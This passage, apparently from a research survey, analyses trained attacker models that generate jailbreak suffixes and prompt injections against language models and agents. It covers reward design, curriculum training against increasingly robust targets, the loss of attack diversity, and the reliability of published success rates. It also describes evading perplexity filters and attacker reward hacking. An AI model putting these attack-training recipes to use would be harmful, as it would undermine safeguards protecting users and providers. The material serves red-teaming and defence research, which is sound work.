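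PPO also had a much smaller budget than AdvPrompterTrain. It made 40 passes over 312 instructions with one suffix each, so if the published algorithm describes the whole run, it scored about 12,500 suffixes. AdvPrompterTrain can evaluate the target model up to 17.5 million times, about 1,400 times as many, although many of those evaluations are of unfinished suffixes. Paulus and colleagues report only one set of PPO hyperparameters and one target model. Their test is good evidence that PPO fails with those settings and that budget, but weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

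Later work contradicts the general conclusion. Wen and colleagues, including Arman Zharmagambetov and Chuan Guo, who also co-wrote the AdvPrompter paper, tested a GRPO method called RL-Hammer on the same harmful instructions, split the same way. It succeeded on 99.04% of test instructions against GPT-4o and 97.11% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The comparison with AdvPrompter is loose, because RL-Hammer's attacker can reword the request, whereas AdvPrompter can only add a suffix. The scores could also be inflated if the classifier that judged success also supplied the training reward. But the same classifier gave much lower scores to another attacker trained by reinforcement learning, from *Jailbreak-R1* (2025), so the training recipe evidently matters a great deal. Even with ten attempts, that attacker succeeded on 47.12% of instructions against GPT-4o and 2.88% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

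### When every attempt fails

Most of the evidence on such recipes comes from prompt injection, a different kind of attack. The target is an agent, a language model that can use tools such as email or a web browser. The attacker plants text in something the agent will read, to make it carry out the attacker's task. The task may be one the agent would do for its user, so the attack has to overcome the agent's training to ignore instructions from outsiders, not a refusal of harmful requests.

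The natural reward for an injection is also harsher, because it is either 1 or 0. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Learning to Inject* that a jailbreak can aim to raise the probability of an affirmative opening, which changes by degrees. An injection succeeds only if the agent calls a specific tool with exactly the right parameters, and making the agent generally more compliant may not achieve that.

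With such a reward, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all attempts fail or all succeed, because every advantage is zero. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the chance of an informative group is

$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K$$

At a success rate of 1% and a group size of 8, about 92% of groups are uninformative, and at a success rate of 0.01%, 99.9% are. Groups of 64 would reduce the 92% to 53%, but each takes eight times as many queries, so the attacker would get fewer informative groups from the same number of queries. Even an attacker with a 50% success rate gets no informative groups if it always succeeds on half its tasks and never on the rest.

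At the start of training against a strong target, $s$ may be so small that no group contains a success, which is called the cold-start problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tests published defences, shows how much training depends on the first few successes. Against one defence, the attacker's early prompts all scored low. Midway through training, a few partly worked, and the attacker quickly refined them into an effective attack.

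### Softer rewards

RL-Hammer gets its early training signal from an easier target. Plain GRPO had reached about 60% success against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model without special defences, but stayed near zero against commercial and defended models. Wen and colleagues therefore send every injection to both an easy target and a robust one. The reward is 1 if both follow it, 0 if neither does, and something in between if only one does. Rewards within a group of attempts can then differ, giving GRPO something to learn from, even when every attempt fails against the robust target.

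Training the attacker on the easy model first and then switching to GPT-4o did not work, because the attacker had become too specialised by then. However, partway through training on an easy model, attackers occasionally produced injections that also worked on a robust one. Joint training on both models rewards those injections as soon as they appear.

Wen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty. Even a coefficient of 0.01 noticeably lowered the attacker's reward. The PPO test on AdvPrompter started with the same coefficient, which may partly explain why it failed, although PPO and GRPO apply the penalty differently. To stop the attacker from producing endless repetitive text, Wen and colleagues rewarded only successful injections in a required format. When they rewarded the format separately, the attacker learned the format at the expense of the attack.

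The training set held 310 attack goals from InjecAgent, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. With eight attempts at each goal in each of 40 passes, training produces about 99,000 injections, and each one is sent to every training target. Wen and colleagues describe the large number of queries as the method's main limitation, and note that a provider might detect and ban an attacker who sends so many.

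On 100 test cases, the attacker trained against GPT-4o succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 0% for the untrained attacker and 1% for the best transferred GCG attack. The success rate was 77% against Claude 4 Sonnet and 72% against GPT-5, where training also used the smaller GPT-5-mini as a target. Wen and colleagues write that the method reaches at least 80% on every target, but both of these rates are lower.

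InjecAgent gives the agent only two tools, one of which the attacker wants it to use. On AgentDojo, a more realistic benchmark, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents completed the attacker's tasks only 63% and 40% of the time even when the user asked for them directly, so RL-Hammer's success rates are closer to the maximum than they look.

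AutoInject, the system in *Learning to Inject*, instead gets its extra signal from a second model, GPT-4o-mini. It keeps the best suffix found so far and prompts GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each new suffix is more likely to succeed than that one. The probability GPT-4o-mini gives to "yes" becomes part of the reward, so two failed suffixes almost always receive different scores. AutoInject reduces the weight of this part as training progresses so that it does not outweigh real successes.

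When every attempt in a group fails, the update depends heavily on GPT-4o-mini's estimates about a different model. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this weakness worse, because even when those estimates are nearly identical, GRPO scales their tiny differences into advantages as large as those from real successes and failures.

Chen and colleagues report that AutoInject had a success rate of 58.00% on AgentDojo against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.60% for the best hand-written template. Against GPT-5-nano, the rates were 11.49% and 1.60%. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections, AutoInject reached 21.88%, while the templates failed completely.

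In these experiments, AutoInject is closer to a search than to a prompter because it trains its small attacker model separately for each pair of user task and attack goal, with up to 260 attempts per pair. The full benchmark's 949 cases could take up to 247,000 attempts, more than twice as many as RL-Hammer's whole training run. Chen and colleagues also found that many of the suffixes they tested transfer to new tasks and models.

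Another group reported some difficulty reproducing AutoInject's results when it trained an attacker of the same size to test its own defence (*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, 2026). Hand-written injections succeeded 82% to 88% of the time on the same targets. The different setting could be the reason for the difficulty, but AutoInject may also need careful tuning.

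### Making more of rare successes

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 0/1 reward and changes how GRPO responds to it. It identifies two ways plain GRPO fails when successes are rare. The attacker may copy the few injections that happened to work so closely that it stops trying anything else. Even if it keeps exploring, the many failures in each group can outweigh the few successes. A success is more informative because it provides an example to build on, while a failure only rules out one way of writing the injection.

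To address the first problem, PISmith adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the attacker spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The bonus is largest when rewards are low and shrinks as they rise. It switches off when entropy exceeds a set level, because otherwise it would dominate early in training, when there is little reward, and the attacker would write random text.

For the second problem, PISmith multiplies the advantage of each success by a factor that depends on the average reward $\bar r$ of the group:

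$$\gamma(\bar r)=1+(\gamma_{\max}-1)\,\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau}\qquad\text{if }\bar r<\tau$$

Above the threshold $\tau$, the factor is 1. With a maximum of 5 and a threshold of 0.5, for example, the factor for a single success in a group of eight is 4, which raises its advantage from 2.65 to about 10.6. The failures' advantages don't change.

The update is then no longer an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected reward. If the factor were very large, failures would hardly count, and the attacker would learn to imitate its own successes. That is close to the fitting step of AdvPrompterTrain, which Paulus and colleagues describe in reinforcement learning terms. The remaining difference is that PISmith has no search to supply better examples than the attacker's own.

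The changes helped where successes were rare but did occur. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, plain GRPO's average reward stayed near zero while PISmith's rose steadily. On InjecAgent with GPT-5-nano as the target, PISmith succeeded 95% of the time with one attempt, compared with 86% for RL-Hammer and 11% for plain GRPO. The PISmith team ran all three methods itself.

### Easier targets first

By September 2026, neither PISmith nor RL-Hammer could train a working attacker against newer models. *Climbing the Hill*, which shares several authors with *PISmith*, trained attackers with both methods against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. Neither method achieved a single success in the tests. Giving successes more weight makes no difference when there are none, and RL-Hammer's easy target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was too different from these models to help. OpenAI has reported success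 against frontier models with its own attacker, GPT-Red, but has not released the training recipe.

The proposed solution is a curriculum of increasingly robust targets. The attacker trains against one target with PISmith, then continues from the same weights against the next. The tests used AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases in three domains, but training used only its GitHub domain. The table gives success rates for one attempt and for ten.

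| Training targets, in order | GPT-5.6-Luna, ASR@1 / ASR@10 | GPT-5.6-Terra, ASR@1 / ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model only (PISmith) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Tested model together with Llama-3.1-8B (RL-Hammer) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 0.4% / 1.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 66.3% / 87.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | not reported | 0.9% / 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 69.6% / 93.8% | 18.3% / 45.0% |

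The result depended almost entirely on the choice of intermediate target. GPT-4o-mini is so easy to attack that the attacker earned rewards with a crude approach that stronger models had learned to reject. The attacker did well against GPT-4o-mini but still had almost nothing to learn from when it moved on to Luna.

Before each stage, the curriculum method tests whether the current attacker ever succeeds against the next target. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano made 1,800 attempts against Terra, ten on each of 180 training cases, and all failed, though its true success rate could have been as high as about 0.17%. After training on Luna, the attacker succeeded against Terra on 1.9% of attempts, and on 6.1% of cases within ten attempts.

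Those two figures imply about 34 successes on only 11 cases. If they had been spread evenly over all cases, about 17% of cases would have had at least one. On the 11 cases, the attacker succeeded roughly three times in ten, enough to make nearly every group of eight informative. So succeeding on 11 cases was apparently enough to start the training that ended at 45.0%. The result also carried over to the domains not used in training, with ASR@10 of 45.0% and 31.7%, compared with 58.3% on GitHub.

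The procedure stops if no available model is both harder to jailbreak than the last one and occasionally jailbroken by the current attacker. An attacker trained against one model can also be the starting point for training against another. The attacker trained against Terra reached an ASR@10 of 35.5% against Muse Spark 1.2, a Meta model it had not encountered in training, and further training raised this to 82.3%. Against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in its family, it reached 7.3% without further training. The researchers could not afford to train against Sol, so it is unknown whether training would raise that rate.

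None of these experiments trained a prompter to write suffixes for harmful requests. The cold-start problem should be milder for that task if the attacker has grey-box access, because the adversarial loss can rank failed suffixes. With black-box access, the attacker can use another model to grade replies. *Learning to Attack and Defend* does this for jailbreaks, using GPT-4.1 to score from 0 to 1 how fully the target's reply meets the harmful request. The attacker's prompt gets a separate score, so the attacker can learn even while the target refuses everything.

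Graded rewards create more opportunities for reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. In one test from *The Attacker Moves Second*, the attacker found that repeating a string many times made the target likely to echo it, which earned a high score that did not reflect the strength of the defence.

### Loss of diversity

Training a prompter on reward alone does nothing to keep its output varied. If two approaches each succeed half the time, any mixture of them has the same expected reward. Chance successes will make one of them more common, and nothing in the objective restores the balance. Narrow output can then stop the learning, because near-identical attempts tend to succeed or fail together, and a group whose attempts all earn the same reward provides no learning signal.

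Before GRPO, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) used PPO in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* to train a small language model to write prompts that would make GPT-2-xl produce toxic text. The reward combined a classifier's score with a diversity term based on how far apart the prompts in a batch were in the target model's internal representation. In two runs, an average of 31% of the target's outputs were toxic, compared with under 1% without adversarial prompts. Without the diversity term, the attacker wrote prompts made up almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the outputs were toxic.

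RL-Hammer's attackers succeed without such a term but settle on a single pattern. According to Wen and colleagues, some of them put the same sentences before and after every goal, so someone could discard the model and reuse those sentences as a universal attack string. Repeated attempts also add little, because they are nearly identical. Different random seeds led to different patterns, so training several attackers is one way to get variety.

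Wen and colleagues then rewarded diversity directly, using four measures of similarity between injections. In each case, the attacker scored well on the measure it was trained on and still succeeded at least 97% of the time. But when the researchers read the injections, they found the same underlying attack. One attacker varied its capital letters and wording to lower the word-overlap score. Another added random, irrelevant questions, which changed the meaning of the text as a whole but not the attack.

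*PIPETTE* (2026) finds the same problem at the level of strategies. It reports that attackers can satisfy diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies, and that their coverage of unfamiliar attacks levels off during training. One likely reason is that repeating a known strategy earns as much reward as discovering a new one. *PIPETTE* therefore keeps a dictionary of the strategies found so far and rewards attacks that the dictionary does not cover.

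*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a similar reward in RL-Hammer's setting. The paper measured how well a fixed set of reference strategies accounted for new attacks. Without the reward, this score rose from 0.797 to 0.860 over five phases of training, so the attacks became more predictable. With the reward, it fell from 0.777 to 0.659.

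*CoFiBreak* (2026), which trains attackers for jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, explains why the usual measures of diversity mislead. Distance between two texts depends partly on what they ask for, so attacks on different topics look diverse even if they use the same trick. *CoFiBreak* instead rewards variety in strategy, as judged by another model, and finds 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the strongest alternative. Its success rate remained high, with an ASR@10 of 98.8% on AdvBench, the set of harmful instructions that Paulus and colleagues also used. However, it recognises only strategies on a fixed list, so it cannot reward a new kind of attack for being new.

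Changing the target during training does not reliably prevent the narrowing either. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, GRPO reduced the variety of attacks even when the target was learning to resist them, and two recent techniques for preserving entropy did not prevent this. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), attackers facing an adapting target lost diversity later than attackers facing a fixed one, but the two groups had converged by the 24th iteration.

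## How have later prompters changed the search and fitting steps?

Most later suffix prompters still learn by imitation, as in the fitting step of AdvPrompterTrain. They differ in where the suffixes come from and in how often searching and fitting repeat. Some start from human-written text, which makes it harder to tell how much the training contributes.

### Imitating the results of a finished search

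In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) dropped the loop. They ran GCG in advance, stored the suffixes that worked, and trained a prompter on them once.

Liao and Sun had noticed that GCG returns the suffix with the lowest loss, but that suffix can fail while others with higher losses succeed. In the failures, the total loss was low but the loss on the first token of the desired response was still high, so the target model opened with a refusal and kept refusing. They then tested all the candidates from each GCG run instead of only the final one. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate on 30 instructions rose from 20% to 77%, although this compares one attempt per instruction with nearly 200,000. The instructions for which any suffix worked had about 12,000 successful suffixes each on average.

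To build the training set, they ran this expanded GCG on 445 AdvBench instructions and kept the 318 with suffixes that worked on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. They sampled 200 suffixes per instruction from across the range of losses, because candidates from the same GCG step differ by only one token. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the resulting set of about 64,000 instruction-suffix pairs.

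The resulting prompter writes 200 suffixes in about four seconds. On 100 other AdvBench instructions, it succeeded on 83% with 50 suffixes per instruction and on 99% with 200. *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a success rate of only 17% with one greedy attempt.

Liao and Sun chose 56 of the 100 test instructions because the expanded GCG had failed on them when it searched for each instruction separately. AmpleGCG succeeded on 96% of these 56 with 100 suffixes each. A fixed list of 257 universal suffixes, which GCG had found using 25 other instructions, succeeded on 80%. Most of the improvement on hard instructions therefore seems to come from reusing suffixes found on other instructions, although Liao and Sun attribute it to a learned mapping from instructions to suffixes. Adapting the suffix to each instruction mattered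 more on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 requests with different topics and wording, where AmpleGCG reached 99% with 200 suffixes and the fixed list reached 80%.

*AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared three pairs of training choices: a pre-trained Llama-2-7B or a randomly initialised one, training on 200 suffixes per instruction or on all the successful ones, and the original filter for successful suffixes or a stricter one. The table gives success rates with 100 attempts on 50 validation instructions.

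| Starting weights | Suffixes used | Filter | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 200 per instruction | Original | 78% |
| Random | All | Original | 74% |
| Pre-trained | 200 per instruction | Original | 93% |
| Pre-trained | All | Original | 96% |
| Pre-trained | All | Stricter | 99% |

Only the effect of pre-training is clear, because the last two gains, of three points each, amount to just one or two instructions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that knowledge of natural language helps the prompter group similar instructions together, even though the suffixes it writes are gibberish. A model that has seen no English apart from 318 instructions can hardly tailor its suffixes to new ones, so its 78% success rate probably comes from suffixes that work on many instructions.

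The full recipe improved results more clearly under a stricter test that required two judges to agree that a reply was harmful. With 100 suffixes, success against Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 81% to 90% on AdvBench and from 79% to 96% on MaliciousInstruct. With 200 suffixes, transfer to newer models stayed weak, at 12% against GPT-4 and 18% against GPT-4o.

Kumar and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 2 protected by circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful content. The prompter failed on all 100 test instructions and succeeded on only 10 of the full 520 in AdvBench. But 43 of the 65 suffixes that worked were not in the training data, so the prompter did more than memorise suffixes.

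### Does the prompter need to read the instruction?

If many GCG suffixes work on instructions they were not written for, a prompter might be able to ignore the instruction. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tests 1,200 GCG suffixes, each optimised for one instruction against Gemma 2, on 741 instructions. The suffixes varied widely in strength, but most worked on at least 2% of the instructions.

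*SALSA* uses a public collection of such suffixes to train a generator that does not take the instruction as input. After removing duplicates and placeholder strings, it keeps 1,686 suffixes, three quarters of them from Gemma 2 and the rest from Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

The generator is a variational autoencoder, made of two small networks. An encoder turns each suffix $s$ into a distribution over a code $z$ of 512 numbers, and a decoder writes the suffix back from the code, one token at a time. Training maximises

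$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid s)}\big[\log p_\theta(s\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid s)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution $p(z)$, so that after training, a random draw from it decodes into a plausible new suffix. The gradient can pass through the sampling of $z$ because the code is continuous and software can compute it as a mean plus scaled noise. The decoder learns the stored suffixes by teacher forcing.

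*SALSA* supports the approach with a bound. Let $\mathrm{Succ}(p)$ be the average success rate of a single suffix drawn from distribution $p$. For the generator $p_\theta$ and the stored collection $p_A$,

$$\big|\mathrm{Succ}(p_\theta)-\mathrm{Succ}(p_A)\big|\le\frac12\sum_s\big|p_\theta(s)-p_A(s)\big|$$

The right-hand side is the total-variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of suffixes. If the stored suffixes succeeded 10% of the time and the distance were 0.03, the generator would succeed between 7% and 13% of the time. At a distance of 0.9, the bound would allow any success rate from 0% to 100%.

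*SALSA* does not estimate the distance, which is probably large. Any suffix outside the collection's 1,686 entries has zero probability under the collection, so the distance is at least the share of generated suffixes that are new. If 90% are new, the distance is at least 0.9. The bound is therefore weakest when the generator writes new suffixes, although *SALSA* presents this ability as its main advantage. The bound also applies to the average success of one attempt, while the headline results allow 100 attempts.

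In an experiment against GPT-4o, with 100 attempts on each of 100 instructions, the generator succeeded on 45% of the instructions, and suffixes drawn at random from its training collection succeeded on 32%. The difference is slightly less than twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not strong evidence that the generator improves on its training data. The best AmpleGCG-Plus configuration reached 22% in the same test, so the collection alone accounts for ten points of the generator's 23-point lead over AmpleGCG-Plus.

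The generator usually needs many attempts to succeed. Against the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, its success rate was 5% with one attempt, 48% with 15, 73% with 25, 84% with 50 and 96% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the last four rates would be 54%, 72%, 92% and 99%. The generator writes 100 suffixes in 0.04 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for AmpleGCG-Plus, but this advantage is limited because the attacker still has to obtain 100 replies from the target model.

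### Training on the prompter's own successes

Sun and colleagues estimate that running GCG to collect AmpleGCG's training data took 636 hours on an A100 processor. In their system, ADV-LLM, the prompter finds its own training suffixes over five rounds, which take about 288 processor-hours in total.

Each round begins with a beam search over all 520 AdvBench instructions. Every suffix starts with a short hand-written passage, which the prompter extends by up to 40 tokens. The search resembles AdvPrompterOpt, with 32 candidates for each of eight beams, but always keeps the eight extended suffixes with the lowest losses. From the 30th token on, it also gets the target model's reply to every beam and stores the suffix if the reply contains no refusal phrase. The prompter then trains on the stored suffixes from all rounds so far, including the hand-written passage, so it learns to write that passage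 itself.

AdvPrompterTrain fits the prompter to the best suffixes found, whether or not they work, while ADV-LLM uses only successes. The loss in ADV-LLM has no readability penalty, and the sampling temperature falls from round to round:

$$T_i=2.3\,e^{-0.5i}+0.7$$

For rounds 0 to 4, this gives temperatures of 3.0, 2.1, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0. The high initial temperature makes the prompter more likely to propose tokens it would otherwise rarely choose. In the three-token example, a temperature of 3 raises C's probability from 0.10 to 0.23. If C started at 0.0001, its probability would rise nearly 300-fold, to about 0.03. As the prompter learns which tokens appear in successful suffixes, the falling temperature concentrates the search on them.

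The search requires only output probabilities, but Sun and colleagues start each prompter as a copy of its target model so that the two share a vocabulary. The method as tested thus also uses the target's weights.

On the 520 AdvBench instructions it trained on, ADV-LLM succeeded with one attempt 54.0% of the time against Llama 2 and 68.7% against Llama 3, as judged by GPT-4. On MaliciousInstruct, which it had not seen, the rates were 10% and 24% with one attempt, and 60% and 98% with 50. The drop in the one-attempt rates probably reflects both overfitting and the different style of the requests, and only a held-out share of AdvBench could separate the two. ADV-LLM still did better on MaliciousInstruct than AmpleGCG, which succeeded against Llama 2 on 2% of instructions with one attempt and 44% with 50.

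*ProAdvPrompter* (Di, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the search from AdvPrompterTrain and adds a second stage without search. In the first stage, the prompter learns to imitate the best suffix found for every instruction, even when that suffix fails, because a lower loss may still help the prompter reach a suffix that works. In the second stage, the prompter writes several suffixes for each instruction by ordinary sampling. The target model replies, a judge marks the successes, and the prompter trains on a filtered set of them. This stage repeats five times and needs only the text of the target's replies.

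This second stage is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. With that reward, failed suffixes contribute nothing to the policy gradient, so before any filtering, the first update on the prompter's own successes points in the same direction as a REINFORCE update without a baseline. The first stage has already produced a prompter that often succeeds, so the method avoids the cold-start problem. That may be why it works and the PPO test by Paulus and colleagues, which started from an untrained prompter, did not.

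The filter removes every instruction with more than a set number of successes, leaving only about 100 examples from instructions where success is rare. The replay buffer in AdvPrompterTrain tends to favour easy instructions instead. When Di and colleagues tested the filter against Llama 3, the prompter trained with it had the highest success rate in their comparison on both training and test instructions. Without the filter, continuing to train was no better than starting again from fresh weights on all the successes.

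Di and colleagues report an ASR@10 of 99.68% against Llama 2 and 97.12% against Llama 3. Both figures were measured on training instructions, with any reply that lacked a refusal phrase counted as a success. On the 104 test instructions, the rate was 99.04% against each model, which is all but one instruction. AdvPrompter with a warm start reached 46.1% and 42.3%. Training against Llama 3 took 11.5 hours, compared with 14 for AdvPrompter, because the second stage allows fewer rounds of the slow search.

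ProAdvPrompter's suffixes are also readable enough to pass most perplexity filters. On 27 requests from another benchmark, a filter on the whole prompt blocked every AmpleGCG suffix but did not lower ProAdvPrompter's success rate of 89%, as judged by a safety classifier. A stricter filter that checked windows of ten tokens lowered that rate to 56%.

### What the hand-written text contributes

ProAdvPrompter also has a hand-written part, a template of about 300 tokens that surrounds each instruction. Di and colleagues took it from Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), who had combined a template with random search. The template alone succeeded almost every time against the less robust Vicuna and Mistral, so a trained prompter could add little. Di and colleagues therefore concentrated on Llama 2 and Llama 3, where the template alone succeeded about 1% of the time.

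The template still matters despite that low figure, because it makes the search more productive. The following rates are for ten attempts at the training instructions, against Llama 2.

| Training | Judge | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter, no template | Refusal phrases | 17.6% |
| Template and first stage | Safety classifier | 52.6% |
| After one round of the second stage | Safety classifier | 83.0% |
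| After all rounds | Safety classifier | 93.6% |

The first row uses a different judge, which checks for refusal phrases and is usually more lenient. Adding the template to the search therefore probably accounts for at least 35 points, and the second stage adds another 41. Di and colleagues do not report results for the second stage without the template. Without it, the second stage would have far fewer successes to learn from, so it may not be possible to separate the two contributions.

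The template may help by making the task simpler, since suffixes no longer have to follow on from a different final word each time. With the template, the prompter's first tokens were concentrated on a few options and its suffixes for different instructions were more alike. The prompter can then learn one general pattern instead of a different suffix for each instruction, but this gives up some of the variety that would be useful in testing.

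The evidence on ADV-LLM is more limited. Sun and colleagues made two changes by hand before any training. They replaced the usual desired response with the phrase each target model tends to use when it agrees to help, and they wrote the opening passage of the suffix. For Llama 3, the first change reduced the average loss from 3.13 to 1.26, and the second reduced it to 0.54. The losses before and after the first change measure the probabilities of different phrases, so part of that drop reflects an easier goal rather than a weaker target model.

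Sun and colleagues do not report how often the passage succeeds by itself or how the method performs without it, so the share of the first round's success that comes from the passage is unknown. They do report success after each round, and found that one round gave similar results to five against most targets. The later rounds helped mainly against Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are more robust.

The closest comparison is with the suffixes that Andriushchenko and colleagues released, which they found by random search from a hand-written start. Sun and colleagues tested 50 of these suffixes with one attempt each, and the attacks succeeded 36% of the time against Llama 2 and 18% against Llama 3. ADV-LLM's rates were higher, at 54.0% and 68.7%, but it also used different starting text.

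Kumar and colleagues added a short, readable affirmative phrase to the end of AmpleGCG-Plus's gibberish suffixes, which raised the success rate against GPT-4 from 12% to 22%. The phrase did not help the original AmpleGCG, whose success rate stayed at 6%.

### Searching with only the target's text

*GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) uses only the target model's replies, whereas the searches described so far use its gradients or probabilities. The prompter first learns from suffixes that another language model, without safety training, wrote for AdvBench instructions. These suffixes are readable but not tailored to any target. The prompter then goes through rounds of searching and fitting against the target model.

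For each instruction, the prompter writes a pool of suffixes and converts each into a vector, using its own internal state after reading the suffix. The search then uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good options when testing them all is impractical. It fits a statistical model that predicts each vector's score and the uncertainty of that prediction. It picks a vector whose predicted score is promising or highly uncertain, tests the corresponding suffix on the target model, and updates its predictions. The scores come from GASPEval, in which another language model answers 21 questions about how harmful the reply is.

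The search can only choose among suffixes the prompter has already written, although Basani and Zhang describe it as exploring a continuous space. To turn a vector back into text, it returns the suffix in the pool whose vector is nearest. If each suffix is written independently and has a 1% chance of working, a pool of ten has a less than 10% chance of containing one that works. Bayesian optimisation can reduce the number of queries needed to find the best suffix in the pool, but it can't find a better one than testing them all would. By contrast, AdvPrompterOpt chooses among candidates at every token, so it can assemble a suffix that the prompter would almost never have written in one pass.

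Any improvement in the pool has to come from the fitting step. GASP uses ORPO, a form of preference training. The prompter imitates the best suffix found, $q^+$, and also learns to prefer it to a worse one, $q^-$, through the additional loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(q^+)}{\mathrm{odds}(q^-)}\right),\qquad \mathrm{odds}(q)=\frac{p_\theta(q\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(q\mid x)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the search in the three-token example tests A and C and selects C over A, imitation alone lowers the logits of both A and B. The preference term lowers A's logit but raises B's, because the search did not reject B. So preference training uses some of the information about rejected suffixes that AdvPrompterTrain discards.

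Basani and Zhang found that ORPO gave higher success rates than plain imitation, and that the prompter did much worse without the search and fitting rounds. Guiding the search with StrongREJECT, a stricter evaluator, lowered the success rate, and they attribute this to the evaluator missing subtler successes. But comparing the full system with the raw prompter doesn't isolate the effect of Bayesian optimisation. Isolating it would require comparing Bayesian optimisation with random selection from the same pool, using the same number of queries.

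On 100 new instructions, with ten attempts each and StrongREJECT as the judge, GASP succeeded 84% of the time against Mistral and 31% against Llama 2, compared with 71% and 4% for AdvPrompter with a warm start. GASP's rate against Llama 2 was 64% when judged by GASPEval, which also guided its training. GASP had no advantage on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. With GASPEval as the judge, it succeeded 72% of the time against Mistral and 38% against Llama 2, compared with 76% and 39% for AdvPrompter. GASP's clearer benefit is that it can train directly against closed models. Basani and Zhang report that it succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-4o and 59% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at a total cost of about $5.

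### The systems side by side

The table shows results against Llama 2 on instructions outside the training set. The instructions, judges and numbers of attempts differ between systems, so the last column can't be used to rank them.

| System | Source of training suffixes | Fitting step | Access used in training | Hand-written text | Result against Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | Beam search guided by the prompter | Repeated imitation of the best suffixes | Output probabilities | None | 7.7% ASR@10, or 46.1% with a warm start (refusal phrases) |
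| AmpleGCG | Successful candidates from GCG | Imitation, once | Gradients | None | 81% ASR@100 (two judges) |
| AmpleGCG-Plus | The same, with more suffixes and a stricter filter | Imitation, once | Gradients | None, or a short added phrase | 90% ASR@100 (two judges) |
| SALSA | 1,686 GCG suffixes from other models | Variational autoencoder, without the instruction | None to the target; gradients of three other models | None | 96% ASR@100, on the 13-billion-parameter version (safety classifier) |
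| ADV-LLM | Beam search guided by the prompter, with falling temperature | Repeated imitation of successes | Output probabilities and, as tested, weights | Opening passage of the suffix | 10% ASR@1, 60% ASR@50 (GPT-4) |
| ProAdvPrompter | Beam search, then the prompter's own samples | Imitation of the best suffixes, then of filtered successes | Output probabilities, then text | Template around the instruction | 99% ASR@10 (refusal phrases) |
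| GASP | Another model's suffixes, then choices from the prompter's own pool | Imitation, then preference training | Text | None reported in the suffix | 31% ASR@10 (StrongREJECT) |

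## How well do trained prompters work, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

Several groups have tested AdvPrompter since its release, so it is the best case for checking how well published success rates hold up.

### AdvPrompter's main experiment

Paulus and colleagues split the 520 instructions of AdvBench into 312 for training, 104 for validation and 104 for testing. They started from the Llama-2-7B base model and trained a separate prompter against each of six open chat models. The table gives success rates on the test instructions as ASR@10/ASR@1, averaged over three training runs. The baselines are universal suffixes from GCG and from the AutoDAN of Zhu and colleagues.

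| Target model | AdvPrompter | AdvPrompter, warm start | Universal GCG | Universal AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 87.5 / 33.4 | 85.6 / 35.6 | 82.7 / 36.7 | 84.9 / 63.2 |
| Vicuna-13B | 67.5 / 19.5 | 74.7 / 23.1 | 81.2 / 29.4 | 78.4 / 23.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 7.7 / 1.0 | 46.1 / 12.5 | 2.1 / 1.0 | 2.1 / 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.1 / 54.3 | 95.9 / 58.7 | 99.0 / 46.2 | 86.5 / 51.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 98.1 / 78.8 | 98.3 / 79.1 | 90.2 / 58.5 | 90.3 / 60.8 |
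| Pythia-12B | 100 / 80.3 | 100 / 84.6 | 100 / 96.8 | 100 / 96.4 |

Paulus and colleagues write that AdvPrompter with ten attempts beats all baselines in most cases. Compared with universal suffixes also given ten attempts, it leads on three of the six target models, ties on Pythia, and trails on Vicuna-13B and Mistral. Its lead on Vicuna-7B is fewer than three instructions out of 104. The clearest gain is on Llama 2, where the warm-started prompter succeeded on about 48 test instructions and each universal method succeeded on about two.

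### How much rests on ten attempts

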